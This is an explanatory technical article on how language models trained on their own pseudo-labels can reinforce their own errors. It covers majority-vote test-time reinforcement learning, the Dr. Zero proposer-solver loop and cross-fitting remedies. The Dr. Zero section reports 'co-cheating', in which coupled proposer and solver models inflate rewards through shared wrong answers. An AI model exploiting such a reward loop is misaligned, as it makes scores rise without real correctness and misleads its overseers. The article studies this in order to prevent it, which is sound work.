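# Preventing self-confirmation in language models trained on their own pseudo-labels: data partitioning, cross-fitting and auxiliary verifiers

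## How self-training can reward a model's own mistakes

In self-training, a model learns from answers it produced itself. This is attractive because correct answers to hard questions are expensive to collect, while unanswered questions and raw documents are plentiful, but no person or outside source has confirmed the model's answers. A model that trains on its own wrong answer becomes more likely to give that answer again, and if the training procedure counts the repetition as a success, it rewards the mistake. A training loop that does this is self-confirming, so its internal score can rise while the model's answers get no better.

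### Sampling, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given a text, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Sampling means drawing one fragment according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. At low values of a setting called temperature, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, and at higher values the answers vary more. Self-training methods rely heavily on this variation because a program can count how often each answer appears across many samples without knowing which answer is correct.

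Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a question with a label, the answer that training treats as correct, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the label more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model samples a response, a reward function assigns it a number, and the algorithm makes responses with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable.

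A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several responses to one question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes that response more or less likely, and how strongly. If all responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has essentially no effect on the model.

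For question answering, the reward function usually compares the response with an answer key. When a person wrote the key, the reward depends on whether the response is correct. In self-training, the key is a pseudo-label, an answer that nobody confirmed. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) explains that the name reflects that these labels are only "pseudo-correct" compared with the true ones. Self-training dates back to the 1960s. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes its classical form, in which a classifier learns from a small set of labelled examples and then predicts labels for unlabelled ones. Predictions above a confidence threshold join the training set, and a new classifier learns from the enlarged set. The language-model loops described below start without a set of true labels.

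The term "confirmation bias" for this fault comes from image recognition. *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017) used it to describe a model that generates its own training targets. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) defined it as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network itself predicted, and work on language models now cites this definition. They trained networks on small photographs, 4,000 of them with true labels and the rest with pseudo-labels. Plain pseudo-labelling fitted the training data well but misclassified 11.4% of validation images. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which makes a network less confident, lowered the error to 7.2%. With only 500 true labels, the error with blending was 32.1%, and Arazo and colleagues also required a minimum number of truly labelled images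 in every training batch.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training loop for a fixed set of questions without answers. For each question, the model samples 64 responses. A program extracts the final answer from each response, and the most frequent answer, the majority vote, becomes the pseudo-label. The procedure then keeps 32 of the 64 responses for training, gives a reward of 1 to those that match the pseudo-label and 0 to the others, and updates the model with GRPO. The next pass through the questions takes a new vote from the updated model's responses, so a question's pseudo-label can change during training.

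Zuo and colleagues used the method to train the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each test set separately, without the answers, and then scored it on the same questions. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the competition problems of AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The trained model also did better with single answers than the original model had done with majority votes, so it had not merely learned to reproduce its first votes. Part of the explanation for the gains is what Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong pseudo-label still gives the right reward, zero, to any wrong response that differs from it.

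Majority voting rewards an error when it is the most common answer. Suppose that 32 of the 64 responses give the same wrong answer, 16 give the correct one and 16 give various other wrong answers. The shared error wins the vote. If the 32 responses kept for training have the same proportions, the 16 that repeat the error earn 1 and the other 16 earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each response with the shared error gets an advantage of +1 and the others, including the correct ones, get −1. The update makes the error more frequent, and it will probably win the next vote by a larger margin. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the consensus trap and reports that rewards became less accurate as training went on.

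Nothing inside the loop distinguishes this case from one in which the majority is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a bias in the model's own majority generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. This still matters because, according to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most methods that build on TTRL continue to rely on answer frequency for their labels or confidence estimates.

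### Agreement and truth

*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses five quantities that make the problem easier to state. Each is a proportion, and knowing the last four would require a perfect outside check.

- Agreement is the share of responses that match the pseudo-label.
- Label truth is the share of pseudo-labels that are correct.
- Solver truth is the share of responses that are correct.
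- False-agreement mass is the share of label-response pairs that match on the same wrong answer.
- Lost credit is the share of pairs in which a correct response earns nothing because the label is wrong.

In the example with 64 responses, the pseudo-label is wrong, so label truth is zero. Half of the responses (32) match the label and are rewarded, so agreement and false-agreement mass are both 50%. Another 16 are correct but go unrewarded because they don't match the label, so solver truth and lost credit are both 25%.

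A simple relation connects these numbers if each question has one correct answer and the program that compares answers makes no errors. Agreement consists of the pairs that match on a correct answer plus the false agreement. Solver truth consists of the same correct matches plus the lost credit. Subtracting one from the other gives:

agreement − solver truth = false-agreement mass − lost credit

In the example, both sides equal 25 percentage points. If false agreement and lost credit are equally large, agreement accurately estimates the solver's average correctness, even though many individual rewards are wrong. Ordinary label noise tends to produce disagreement and lost credit. Self-confirmation turns disagreement into false agreement, so agreement then overstates what the model can do.

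### The proposer-solver loop of Dr. Zero

TTRL needs a supply of questions, while some other self-training loops generate their own. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) describes one for search agents, which are language models that can query a search engine before they answer. Two copies of the same starting model act as proposer and solver. Neither receives questions or answers from people, and their outside source of knowledge is a search engine over English Wikipedia.

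1. The proposer receives a document and a required number of hops, from one to four. A hop is an entity or fact in the chain that leads from the document to the answer. For a question with three hops the proposer starts from something in the document and makes two searches.
2. It writes a question and a short answer. The answer is the pseudo-label.
3. The solver receives the question without the document, searches if necessary, and produces five responses.
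4. A program counts how many of the five match the pseudo-label exactly. This count, k, determines the proposer's reward, and an update makes highly rewarded kinds of question more likely. The update compares each question with others that have the same number of hops.
5. After 50 such updates the proposer writes a set of questions for training. The solver trains on them for 50 updates with GRPO, earning 1 for a response that matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

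The next iteration begins with the improved solver in step 3. Yue and colleagues ran three iterations.

The proposer's reward for difficulty is

(5 − k)/4 if 0 < k < 5, and 0 if k = 0 or k = 5.

The proposer therefore receives a reward of 1 for one match, 0.75 for two, 0.5 for three and 0.25 for four. It receives nothing for five matches, because the question is too easy to be useful, or for zero matches, because the question is probably too hard or its label is wrong. As the solver improves, questions that used to earn a reward become too easy to earn one, which pushes the proposer towards harder questions. The proposer also receives a separate reward of up to 0.5 for correct format, so a well-formed question with zero matches loses only the difficulty reward.

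The 3-billion-parameter Dr. Zero model averaged 32.6% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 32.7% for Search-R1, a search agent that learned from human-annotated questions. The 7-billion-parameter Dr. Zero model reached 37.2% after two iterations but dropped to 36.0% after the third. Yue and colleagues report technical failures in the larger model's training runs, and it is unclear from the benchmark scores alone whether wrong labels also contributed to the drop.

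The design includes protections against wrong labels. The proposer's instructions require that the document or the search results support every hop, and the proposer earns no difficulty reward for a wrong label that none of the solver's responses reproduce (k = 0). Yue and colleagues write that these measures reduce incorrect answers but do not eliminate them. The second protection works only if the solver does not give the same wrong answer, and training can undermine that condition.

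### A wrong answer that earns 0.75

Yue and colleagues reproduce a document about the businessman Robert Holmes à Court. According to the text, he studied forestry at the University of Auckland and at Massey University, "where he graduated" with a degree in agricultural science in 1962. The proposer asked which university awarded the degree and correctly answered Massey, but the sentence is easy to misread. If the proposer had answered Auckland and the question had entered training, the solver could have partly learned the error.

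In a later iteration, the proposer receives the same document, writes another question about the degree and again gives Auckland as the answer. Two of the solver's five responses are now Auckland and three are Massey, so k = 2 and the proposer's reward is (5 − 2)/4 = 0.75. The three Massey responses are correct but count as failures, which makes the question look difficult.

Now suppose a solver that never trained on the error answers the same question. It finds the biography and answers "Massey" all five times, so k = 0 and the proposer earns no difficulty reward. The question and label are the same in both cases, so the 0.75 difference in reward comes entirely from the solver's training history.

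If the solver had learned the error completely and said Auckland five times, the proposer would also have earned nothing. The reward is thus highest for errors that the solver has half learned. A short calculation makes this more exact. Let each response repeat the wrong label with probability p, independently of the other responses. The expected difficulty reward is then

1.25 × [(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁵].

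The proposer's reward is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at about 0.67 when p is close to one third. An error that the solver repeats one time in fifty brings a reward of about 0.10, and one that it repeats nine times in ten brings about 0.12. The same formula applies to a correct label that the solver finds with probability p, so a hard question with a right answer brings the same reward as a mistake that the solver makes equally often.

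Other reward formulas peak at a different match rate but still have this problem. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop in which one model writes questions from documents and then answers them without seeing the documents. The reward for writing a question peaks when half of the responses match the answer taken from the document. With eight responses per question, four matches earn 1, two earn about 0.82 and none earns about 0.04. Liu and colleagues argue that taking answers from real documents keeps the loop factual. This should reduce wrong labels, but a sentence in a real document can still be misread, as in the Massey University example.

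The example started with a solver that had already learned the error, which can happen through GRPO's advantage calculation. If none of the five training responses gives Auckland as the answer, all advantages are zero and the wrong label has no effect. If one does, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so that response has an advantage of +2, while each of the other four, including any correct ones, has −0.5. A matching response gets its largest advantage when it is the only match. In Dr. Zero, a first match is more likely than chance would suggest because the proposer and solver start from the same model and use the same search engine, so a sentence that misleads the proposer may well mislead the solver.

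### Return paths and points of intervention

A wrong label in this loop trains the solver to repeat the error more often. The solver also scores the proposer's new questions, and when it repeats the error there, the proposer is rewarded for producing more questions of the same kind. Chen and colleagues call this scoring arrangement coupled feedback, because the solver that learned from a document's earlier questions also scores the later ones. They reran Dr. Zero with newer models and found that false agreement grew over the rounds. They call this outcome co-cheating, but add that the term does not imply intentional coordination between the two models.

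TTRL's questions are fixed, so its errors cannot return through a proposer. They return through the labels, because the model trained on one wrong vote also produces the next vote. In Dr. Zero, the solver never writes labels, so its errors affect later labels only through the proposer's reward. SPICE has an additional path because the same parameters serve as proposer and solver, so what the model learns from answering questions can directly change how it writes them.

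The distinction matters for prevention because blocking one path can leave the other open. A procedure can discard questions whose labels look unreliable before training on them. It can replace the proposer's answer, which serves as the label, with a better supported one. Or it can keep the questions and labels and change the scorer, the solver whose responses determine the proposer's reward.

Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of remedy. Their multi-sample verification (MSV) compares repeated answers given with and without the source document to decide which questions to admit and how to label them. It relies on the model being trained, so an error the model makes consistently can pass the check. Their other method, CrossFit, changes the scorer, so that a solver trained on one group of documents scores only questions from the other group. In the example, the solver that scores the question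 about Holmes à Court would not have trained on his biography. However, the main solver still trains on every admitted question, so if the label is "Auckland", it learns that answer.

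## Theory: what agreement among samples can show

A majority vote can produce a wrong label in two ways. The model may favour a wrong answer, so that most of its responses share the error. Wang and colleagues call this population-majority bias. Or the sampled responses may, by chance, not reflect the model's preference, for example when a model that favours the right answer gives a wrong one in most of a small batch. They call this finite-rollout variation, a rollout being one sampled response. Drawing more responses reduces the variation but not the bias.

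### The error of a majority vote

The analysis takes one question with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single response is correct and m the number of responses, which is odd so that there are no ties. The responses are independent draws from a model whose parameters stay fixed. Three further quantities describe the vote:

- B is 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong (ρ below 1/2) and 0 if it is right.
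- V is the probability that the majority among the m responses differs from the model's most likely answer.
- U is the probability that the majority is wrong.

They satisfy an exact formula:

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

If the model favours the right answer, B is 0 and the vote is wrong with probability V. If it favours the wrong one, B is 1 and the vote is wrong with probability 1 − V, so only an unrepresentative batch can produce a correct label. V itself has an upper bound:

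V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that the average of independent draws is far from its expected value. Here the average is the share of the m sampled responses that are correct, and its expected value is ρ. The vote differs from the model's more likely answer only if the observed share falls on the other side of 1/2 from ρ. The probability that it deviates from ρ by at least t in a given direction is at most exp(−2mt²).

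If ρ is 0.6, the bound on the vote's error is 0.27 with 65 responses, about as many as TTRL draws, and 0.006 with 257. The bound is loose, and the exact probabilities are about 0.05 and less than 0.001. If ρ is 0.4, it is equally far from 1/2 and the bound on V is the same, but the vote is wrong with probability at least 0.73 for 65 responses and 0.994 for 257, so extra responses make the wrong label more likely to win. When ρ is close to 1/2, extra responses have little effect. At ρ = 0.51, the bound falls below 0.05 only after about 15,000 responses.

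Over a set of questions, the average error of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model favours a wrong answer as samples are added. If 80 of 100 questions have ρ = 0.6 and the other 20 have ρ = 0.4, a single response per question is wrong 44% of the time on average, while a vote among 257 responses is wrong on almost exactly 20% of the questions. Voting removes more than half of the errors, but further samples cannot remove the rest. Wang and colleagues include this share in an upper bound on the error of a model trained on the votes. More training examples shrink the bound's term for limited data but do not reduce this share.

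An upper bound does not prove that every wrong label does harm. The two-answer case is also harsher than TTRL's usual setting, where a wrong label can still correctly deny reward to other wrong answers (a "lucky hit"). With only two possible answers, every response that differs from a wrong label is correct and goes unrewarded.

### More than two possible answers

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with far less than half of the responses. What matters is its margin Δ, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, give the corresponding bound. If Δ is positive and there are K possible answers, a vote among m independent responses is wrong with probability at most

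(K − 1) exp(−mΔ²/2).

The factor K − 1 accounts for the chance that any one of the wrong answers overtakes the correct one. With two answers, Δ equals 2ρ − 1 and the expression reduces to the earlier bound.

A model's accuracy on a question is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of its vote. Suppose one model is correct 30% of the time and gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. Its margin is 0.2, and with 257 responses the vote is wrong with probability at most 0.04. Another model is correct 45% of the time but gives the same wrong answer the other 55% of the time. Its margin is −0.1, so a vote over many responses will usually pick the wrong answer.

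Vakada and colleagues checked the direction of these predictions on 64 questions from MATH-500. They drew 64 responses per question and took votes among growing numbers of them. The labels were more accurate when the vote included more responses, and on questions where the leading answer was further ahead of the runner-up. That lead is observable, unlike Δ, but it estimates Δ only if the leading answer is correct.

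The same group separately trained models on MATH-500, once with votes and once with the true answers. When all parameters were trainable, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B reached 77.0% with votes and 87.9% with true answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model, reached 83.8% and 85.1%. Vakada and colleagues think its gap was smaller because its votes were already close to the truth. But the models were tested on the same questions they were trained on, so the runs with true answers had trained on the test answers. The gaps therefore probably overstate how much wrong votes would lower scores on new questions.

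### Why samples cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose a model answers A to a question 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. These frequencies would occur if A were correct and ρ were 0.6, or if B were correct and ρ were 0.4. A program that receives only the responses gets data with the same distribution in both cases, so it will choose A equally often. Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when even unlimited data of the available kind cannot determine it, and the bias of a model's own majority is unidentifiable in this sense.

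Information from outside the model, such as a program's calculation or a person's answer, can settle whether the answer the samples agree on is correct. A labelled test gives weaker information. If the model's votes are right on 80% of similar questions, a new vote deserves about 80% confidence, but the test does not show which votes are wrong. The link that Vakada and colleagues found between consensus and accuracy is information of this kind. They needed true answers to measure it, and it may not be as strong on subjects the model understands less well.

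### A remedy for unstable votes

Wang and colleagues therefore designed their training method, PC-Dr.DPO, to target only the variation. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same question, making the winner in each pair more likely relative to the loser. For each question, the model produces 32 responses. The procedure chooses a label and forms eight pairs, each with one response that matches the label and one that does not.

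The size of the majority then determines how much each pair counts. Let κ be the share of responses that give the most common answer, and let ν be how strongly the model being trained already prefers a pair's winner to its loser, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pair's weight is proportional to ν^(1/β), where β = 2κ. If two pairs have ν of 0.8 and 0.4, their weights are about 0.60 and 0.40 when the most common answer has 90% of the responses, and 0.76 and 0.24 when it has 30%. A weak majority therefore shifts weight towards pairs with high ν, which change the model little because it already prefers their winners.

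The method chooses labels using a score instead of a simple count of answers. The score favours answers whose responses the previous update made more likely. The method also stores the responses to a question once all 32 agree on the answer. If a later vote contradicts the stored answer, the method discards the new pairs and trains the model to reproduce the stored responses.

The tests compared PC-Dr.DPO with TTRL and two other label-free methods on five models and six benchmarks. PC-Dr.DPO beat the best baseline in 18 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, tied it exactly in four, and did worse in six. In the remaining two, every method's training collapsed. On MATH-500, its advantage over TTRL ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. The largest difference came on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, where TTRL lowered the smallest general-purpose model's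 score from 39.5% to 10.9% and PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%.

None of this corrects a shared error. A decisive majority for a wrong answer has a high κ, so the method treats it as stable and restrains the update less. If all 32 responses agree on the wrong answer, the store protects the mistake from later correction.

### Repeated training as sharpening

The decomposition describes one vote with a fixed model, but training changes the model after each update. A separate line of theory covers repeated updates. Its starting question is why accuracy should ever rise, since a model that learns only from its own output receives no new information.

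Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that a model already contains better answers than it usually produces. They define a self-reward as any score for a response that depends only on the model, such as the probability the model assigns to it. Sharpening is training that shifts the model towards responses with a higher self-reward. Majority voting also uses a self-reward, because it approximately scores each response by the total probability of all responses with the same final answer.

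Their theorems concern how many samples sharpening needs when the self-reward is the response's own probability. That number grows with the average of 1/p over the questions, where p is the probability that the original model produces its highest-scoring response. If p is 1/10 on half of the questions and 1/100 on the other half, this average is 55. The theorems guarantee that training can reach the highest-scoring response, but not that this response is correct. Huang and colleagues tested that separate assumption by drawing 50 responses and keeping the most probable one. This beat ordinary sampling for every model and task they tried. It did not always beat greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most likely next token at every step, and in some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. One cause was that a model was so weak at the task that its probabilities were a poor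 signal.

For majority voting, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where repeated training leads. They consider an objective that rewards responses for matching the vote and penalises the model for moving away from its current state. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. An update carried through to its optimum would change p to

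cp / (cp + 1 − p),

where c is a constant above 1 that is larger when the penalty is weaker. In other words, the update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by c. Take the earlier example, in which half of the responses share an error and a quarter are correct, and let c be 3. After three full updates the shared error has a probability of 96% and the correct answer less than 2%. Real training takes a single step after each vote and covers only part of this distance.

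He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability p converges to 1 if that answer stays the same throughout and every update raises p. The model then always gives the answer that won its first vote. Sharpening thus helps on questions where the initial majority answer is correct and entrenches the error on the others.

To observe this, the same group trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding confident responses instead of using the vote. On 22 of them, training made the model more confident without changing whether its preferred answer was right. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. Vakada and colleagues report a clearer case of entrenchment on a benchmark of mathematics questions about images. After training on its own votes, their model answered 0 to all 49 questions about an age gap, although this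 changed its total score by only one problem.

The theorem does not limit what a model can learn when it trains on many questions at once, because its first condition often fails in that setting. An update for one question also changes the model's answers to others. Wang et al. found that models trained on MATH-500 learned to solve some problems that their initial votes had got wrong, but stopped solving some that the votes had got right. Even wrong labels can improve answers to other questions. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all of the initial votes were wrong, and its scores on two mathematics competitions still rose. They suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally, and that the added confidence helps on other problems where the model already favours the right answer. On larger question sets, longer training eventually reduced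 accuracy.

Self-training can also gain from structure in the unlabelled data. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* analyses a simple classifier that starts with some true labels and has to separate two clusters of points. Self-training performs nearly as well as training with true labels throughout when the clusters are of similar size, but falls well short when one is much larger, unless the procedure includes special corrections. TTRL has no true labels at the start and no clusters of this kind.

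### What independent views would add

Agreement is better evidence of truth when the parties to it make their mistakes independently. The classic result on this point concerns co-training, a method that the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell analysed in 1998. Each example has two separate descriptions, called views. For a web page, one view could be the words on the page and the other the words in links that point to it. The analysis makes three assumptions:

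- Each view contains enough information to determine the label.
- The views are independent given the true label. Among pages of the same class, the words on a page do not help to predict the words in its links.
- One view comes with a weak classifier that does at least slightly better than guessing.

In the formal version of the second assumption, which *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) writes out, A is any set of values of the first view and B any set of values of the second:

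P(A and B | label) = P(A | label) × P(B | label)

Blum and Mitchell proved that unlabelled examples are then enough to learn the best possible classifier. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) adds that the weak classifier may itself need a few true labels.

The mechanism resembles voting, but it averages over different examples. Suppose the weak classifier labels pages from their own words and is right for 60% of the pages in each class. Since the views are independent, its error rate is about the same for every link text. About 60% of sports pages with a certain link text receive the label "sport", as do about 40% of non-sports pages with a different link text. A second classifier that sees only the links can choose the more common label for each link text and be right in both cases. Errors that would decide a vote on a single question average out here because they are unrelated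 to the link text.

When two views are independent, or only weakly dependent, the share of examples on which their classifiers disagree is an upper bound on the error rate of each, according to *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011). For example, two classifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, disagree on 18% of examples. They would also disagree on 18% if each were wrong 90% of the time, so the theory requires classifiers that start out better than guessing.

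Responses from one model are independent only once the model and the question are fixed, which is all the bounds on voting require. Co-training needs independence across examples with the same label, and the responses fail this condition because they share whatever makes a particular question misleading for the model. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 80 questions and 10% of the time on 20 others. Its error rate is 26%, but two responses to the same question disagree only 18% of the time, so the disagreement rate is no longer an upper bound on the error rate. Both responses are wrong 17% of the time, compared with about 7% if the errors were independent across questions.

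Rewording the question is one attempt to create a second view. Co-Reward, a baseline that Wang and colleagues tested, also rewards a response for matching the majority answer to a rephrased question. It scored higher than plain TTRL in only 2 of the 30 combinations. This comparison does not measure independence directly, but it gives little reason to think that paraphrasing adds much independence.

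Co-training can work without strict independence. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) discusses weak dependence, large disagreement between the learners, and expansion. Expansion means, roughly, that the examples that can be labeled confidently from one view keep including enough that cannot yet be labeled from the other, so correct labels continue to spread. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* extends Blum and Mitchell's theorem to dependent views. All of these conditions require that one learner can supply something the other lacks. Repeated responses to the same prompt do not meet that requirement, and a second model meets it only to the extent that its errors differ. Multi-sample verification comes closer because only some of its answers draw on the source document, but the same parameters produce them all.

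## Theory: cross-fitting in statistics and in self-training

Two models are also less likely to share an error if they trained on different data. Statisticians use this idea in cross-fitting, which fits a model on one part of the data, applies it only to the part it has not seen, and then swaps the parts. The split helps because a flexible model reproduces some of the noise in its training data along with the general pattern, so it looks more accurate on that data than it is. A solver that memorises wrong pseudo-labels likewise looks more accurate than it is when it is scored against them.

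### The partially linear model

The standard account is by Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. They estimate the effect of one variable on another when many other influences are present. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, discuss an example from MTurk, a website where people do small paid jobs. The question is how much faster a job finds a worker if it pays more. Let Y be the logarithm of the time until someone takes the job, D the logarithm of its pay, and X everything else known about it, including its text description. The model is

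Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

Here θ is the effect of pay on the waiting time, g(X) is the contribution of the job's other features, and m(X) is the average pay for jobs with those features. The noise term U averages zero for every combination of X and D, and the noise term V averages zero for every value of X. The model is called partially linear because it is linear in pay, while g can have any shape.

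Nobody knows g and m, so a learning algorithm supplies estimates ĝ and m̂. The estimator of the effect, with sums over all jobs, is

θ̂ = Σ (D − m̂(X)) (Y − ĝ(X)) / Σ (D − m̂(X)) D.

Suppose that m̂ is exactly right but ĝ reproduces a share s of each job's deviation from g:

ĝ(X) = g(X) + s(Y − g(X)).

Then Y − ĝ(X) equals (1 − s)(θD + U), and the estimate is close to (1 − s)θ. If s is 10%, the estimated effect is about 10% too small, because the overfitted function has absorbed part of the effect.

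More data usually reduces overfitting, but the resulting bias may shrink more slowly than the standard error, the typical size of the random error. Chernozhukov and colleagues use this example with s = 1/N^(1/2 − ε), where N is the number of observations and ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.1, θ is 1, and U and V have equal variance, then with 10,000 observations the bias is about 0.025 and the standard error is about 0.01. With a million observations, they are about 0.004 and 0.001. The bias has grown from 2.5 to 4 standard errors, so confidence intervals become more misleading as the data set grows.

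In general, the error of θ̂ contains an average of the products

V × (ĝ(X) − g(X)).

If ĝ is fitted to the same jobs, its error at each job depends on that job's noise, so the products may not average to zero. If it is fitted to the other half of the data, its error at a job depends only on X and on other jobs. V averages zero for every X, so the products do too, and their random variation shrinks as ĝ becomes more accurate. Swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates uses all the data. The data can also be split into more than two parts, called folds. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five folds often worked better than two because each model then trains on more data.

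A simulation by Ahrens and colleagues shows how large the problem can be. The true effect was zero, but the treatment was related to the noise in the outcome, so an ordinary regression found an effect of about 0.5. The usual remedy is to replace the treatment with a prediction based on instruments, which are variables that influence the treatment but are unrelated to that noise. The simulation had 1,000 observations and 200 instruments, six of which mattered. When boosted trees, a flexible learning method, made predictions for their own training data, the average estimate was still 0.37 because the predictions reproduced the noise that the instruments should have removed. Cross-fitting brought the average to −0.02 and raised the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value from 0% to 96%. The biased estimates were stable despite being inaccurate, varying only about a third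 as much across simulated data sets as the cross-fitted ones.

How much a model gains from cross-fitting depends on how much it memorises. In *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN, a pretrained network that predicts from labelled examples in its input without updating its parameters. With 200 observations and no cross-fitting, only 66% of its 95% intervals contained the true effect, even though the underlying relationships were simple. This was consistent with TabPFN memorising the treatment labels. In some other settings, the intervals were nearly correct without cross-fitting.

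### What the orthogonal score adds

Cross-fitting does not remove every error in ĝ. Learning algorithms deliberately simplify their estimates to avoid following noise, and this creates systematic errors, known as regularisation bias, that also appear on new data. Whether they affect θ̂ depends on the score, the expression whose average the estimator sets to zero. The simplest choice is

D × (Y − θD − ĝ(X)).

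An error in ĝ is multiplied by D, which does not average zero, so it passes directly into the estimate. The estimator above instead uses

(D − m̂(X)) × (Y − θD − ĝ(X)).

The remaining bias now depends on the product of the errors in m̂ and ĝ. If each error has a typical size of 0.1, their product averages at most 0.01. Statisticians call such a score Neyman orthogonal, meaning that the derivative of its expected value with respect to the estimated functions is zero at their true values. Small errors in those functions therefore have almost no effect on the expected value.

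With 10,000 observations, 0.01 is about the size of the standard error. A common condition therefore requires the errors in both functions to shrink faster than 1/N^(1/4), which is 0.1 here. Under that condition, with independent observations and some technical assumptions, Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that θ̂ is approximately normally distributed around the true effect. Researchers can then calculate confidence intervals as if they knew g and m. The proof relies on both an orthogonal score and cross-fitting. In simulations by Ahrens and colleagues, cross-fitting helped little without an orthogonal score, and the intervals from orthogonal scores were often unreliable without cross-fitting.

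### Counting shared errors

In self-training, we measure agreement between labels and responses, which changes when questions are excluded from the solver's training. If a proposer writes 1,000 questions and 100 of them have wrong labels, a solver that trained on all of them and memorised the labels will agree with all 1,000 labels, including the 100 wrong ones.

Two solvers could instead each train on half of the questions and answer the other half. If they are right on 80% of the 900 correctly labelled questions, their answers match 720 of those labels. If they also repeat the wrong label on 5% of the other 100, that adds 5 matches. Shared errors then make up 5 of the 725 matches, or 0.7%, down from 10%.

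Agreement still does not measure correctness accurately. If the held-out solvers also answer 80 of the 100 wrongly labelled questions correctly, their solver truth is 80% but their agreement is 72.5%. The difference of 7.5 percentage points is the lost credit (8%) minus the false-agreement mass (0.5%). The memorising solver's agreement was 100% and its solver truth 90%, so exclusion has replaced an overestimate with an underestimate.

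The effect of exclusion on a proposer also depends on the reward formula. Under Dr. Zero's formula, if each response has a 5% chance of repeating a wrong label, that label's expected difficulty reward is 0.22. This is about a third of the maximum, but more than the reward for a fully memorised error. Exclusion therefore removes most of the reward for half-learned errors, but some wrong labels are still rewarded.

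### Why the split must follow groups

The count applies when each wrong label appears only once. Suppose instead the 100 wrong labels come from 50 misread documents, each of which produced two questions with the same wrong answer. Random assignment puts the two copies in different halves about 50% of the time, and the solver that scores each copy has then trained on the other. If one copy is enough for a solver to learn the error, the number of shared errors rises from 5 to about 52.

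With five questions per document, the chance that all the other copies land in the same half as the scored question is 1 in 16, and shared errors rise to about 94. If every wrong label has a copy in both halves, all 100 errors are shared again and the benefit disappears. More folds make this worse. With five folds, each solver trains on four fifths of the questions, so even two copies per error produce about 81 shared errors.

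The remedy is to keep all related items in one fold. Ahrens and colleagues note that when statisticians have repeated observations of each person or company, they keep each one's full history in a single fold. Chen and colleagues assign whole source documents to folds for the same reason. When they split by question instead, false agreement fell only modestly.

It can be difficult to decide which documents to keep on the same side of a split. Two documents may repeat the same false claim, or one may quote the other, so a split by document can leave copies on both sides. Chen and colleagues list connected sources as an open problem. Errors from pretraining are harder still, because both solvers start from the same model. If 40 of the 100 wrong labels match mistakes that the starting model already makes, and training does not correct them, the held-out solvers repeat those 40 however the documents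 are divided, along with about 3 of the other 60.

### Related methods

Cross-prediction also uses folds to keep a model from judging its own training data. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Cross-prediction-powered inference*, developed it for estimating an average from a few true labels and many unlabelled examples. They divide the labelled examples into, for instance, ten folds and train ten models, each on nine of them. The estimate is

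average prediction on the unlabelled examples − average of (prediction − true label) on the held-out labelled examples.

If the predictions average 62% and the held-out predictions are 5 percentage points too high on average, the estimate is 57%. The correction works because a model is trained on neither its held-out labelled examples nor the unlabelled ones, so the average error is the same in both groups. A model that had memorised the labelled examples would show no error on them, and the correction would wrongly be zero.

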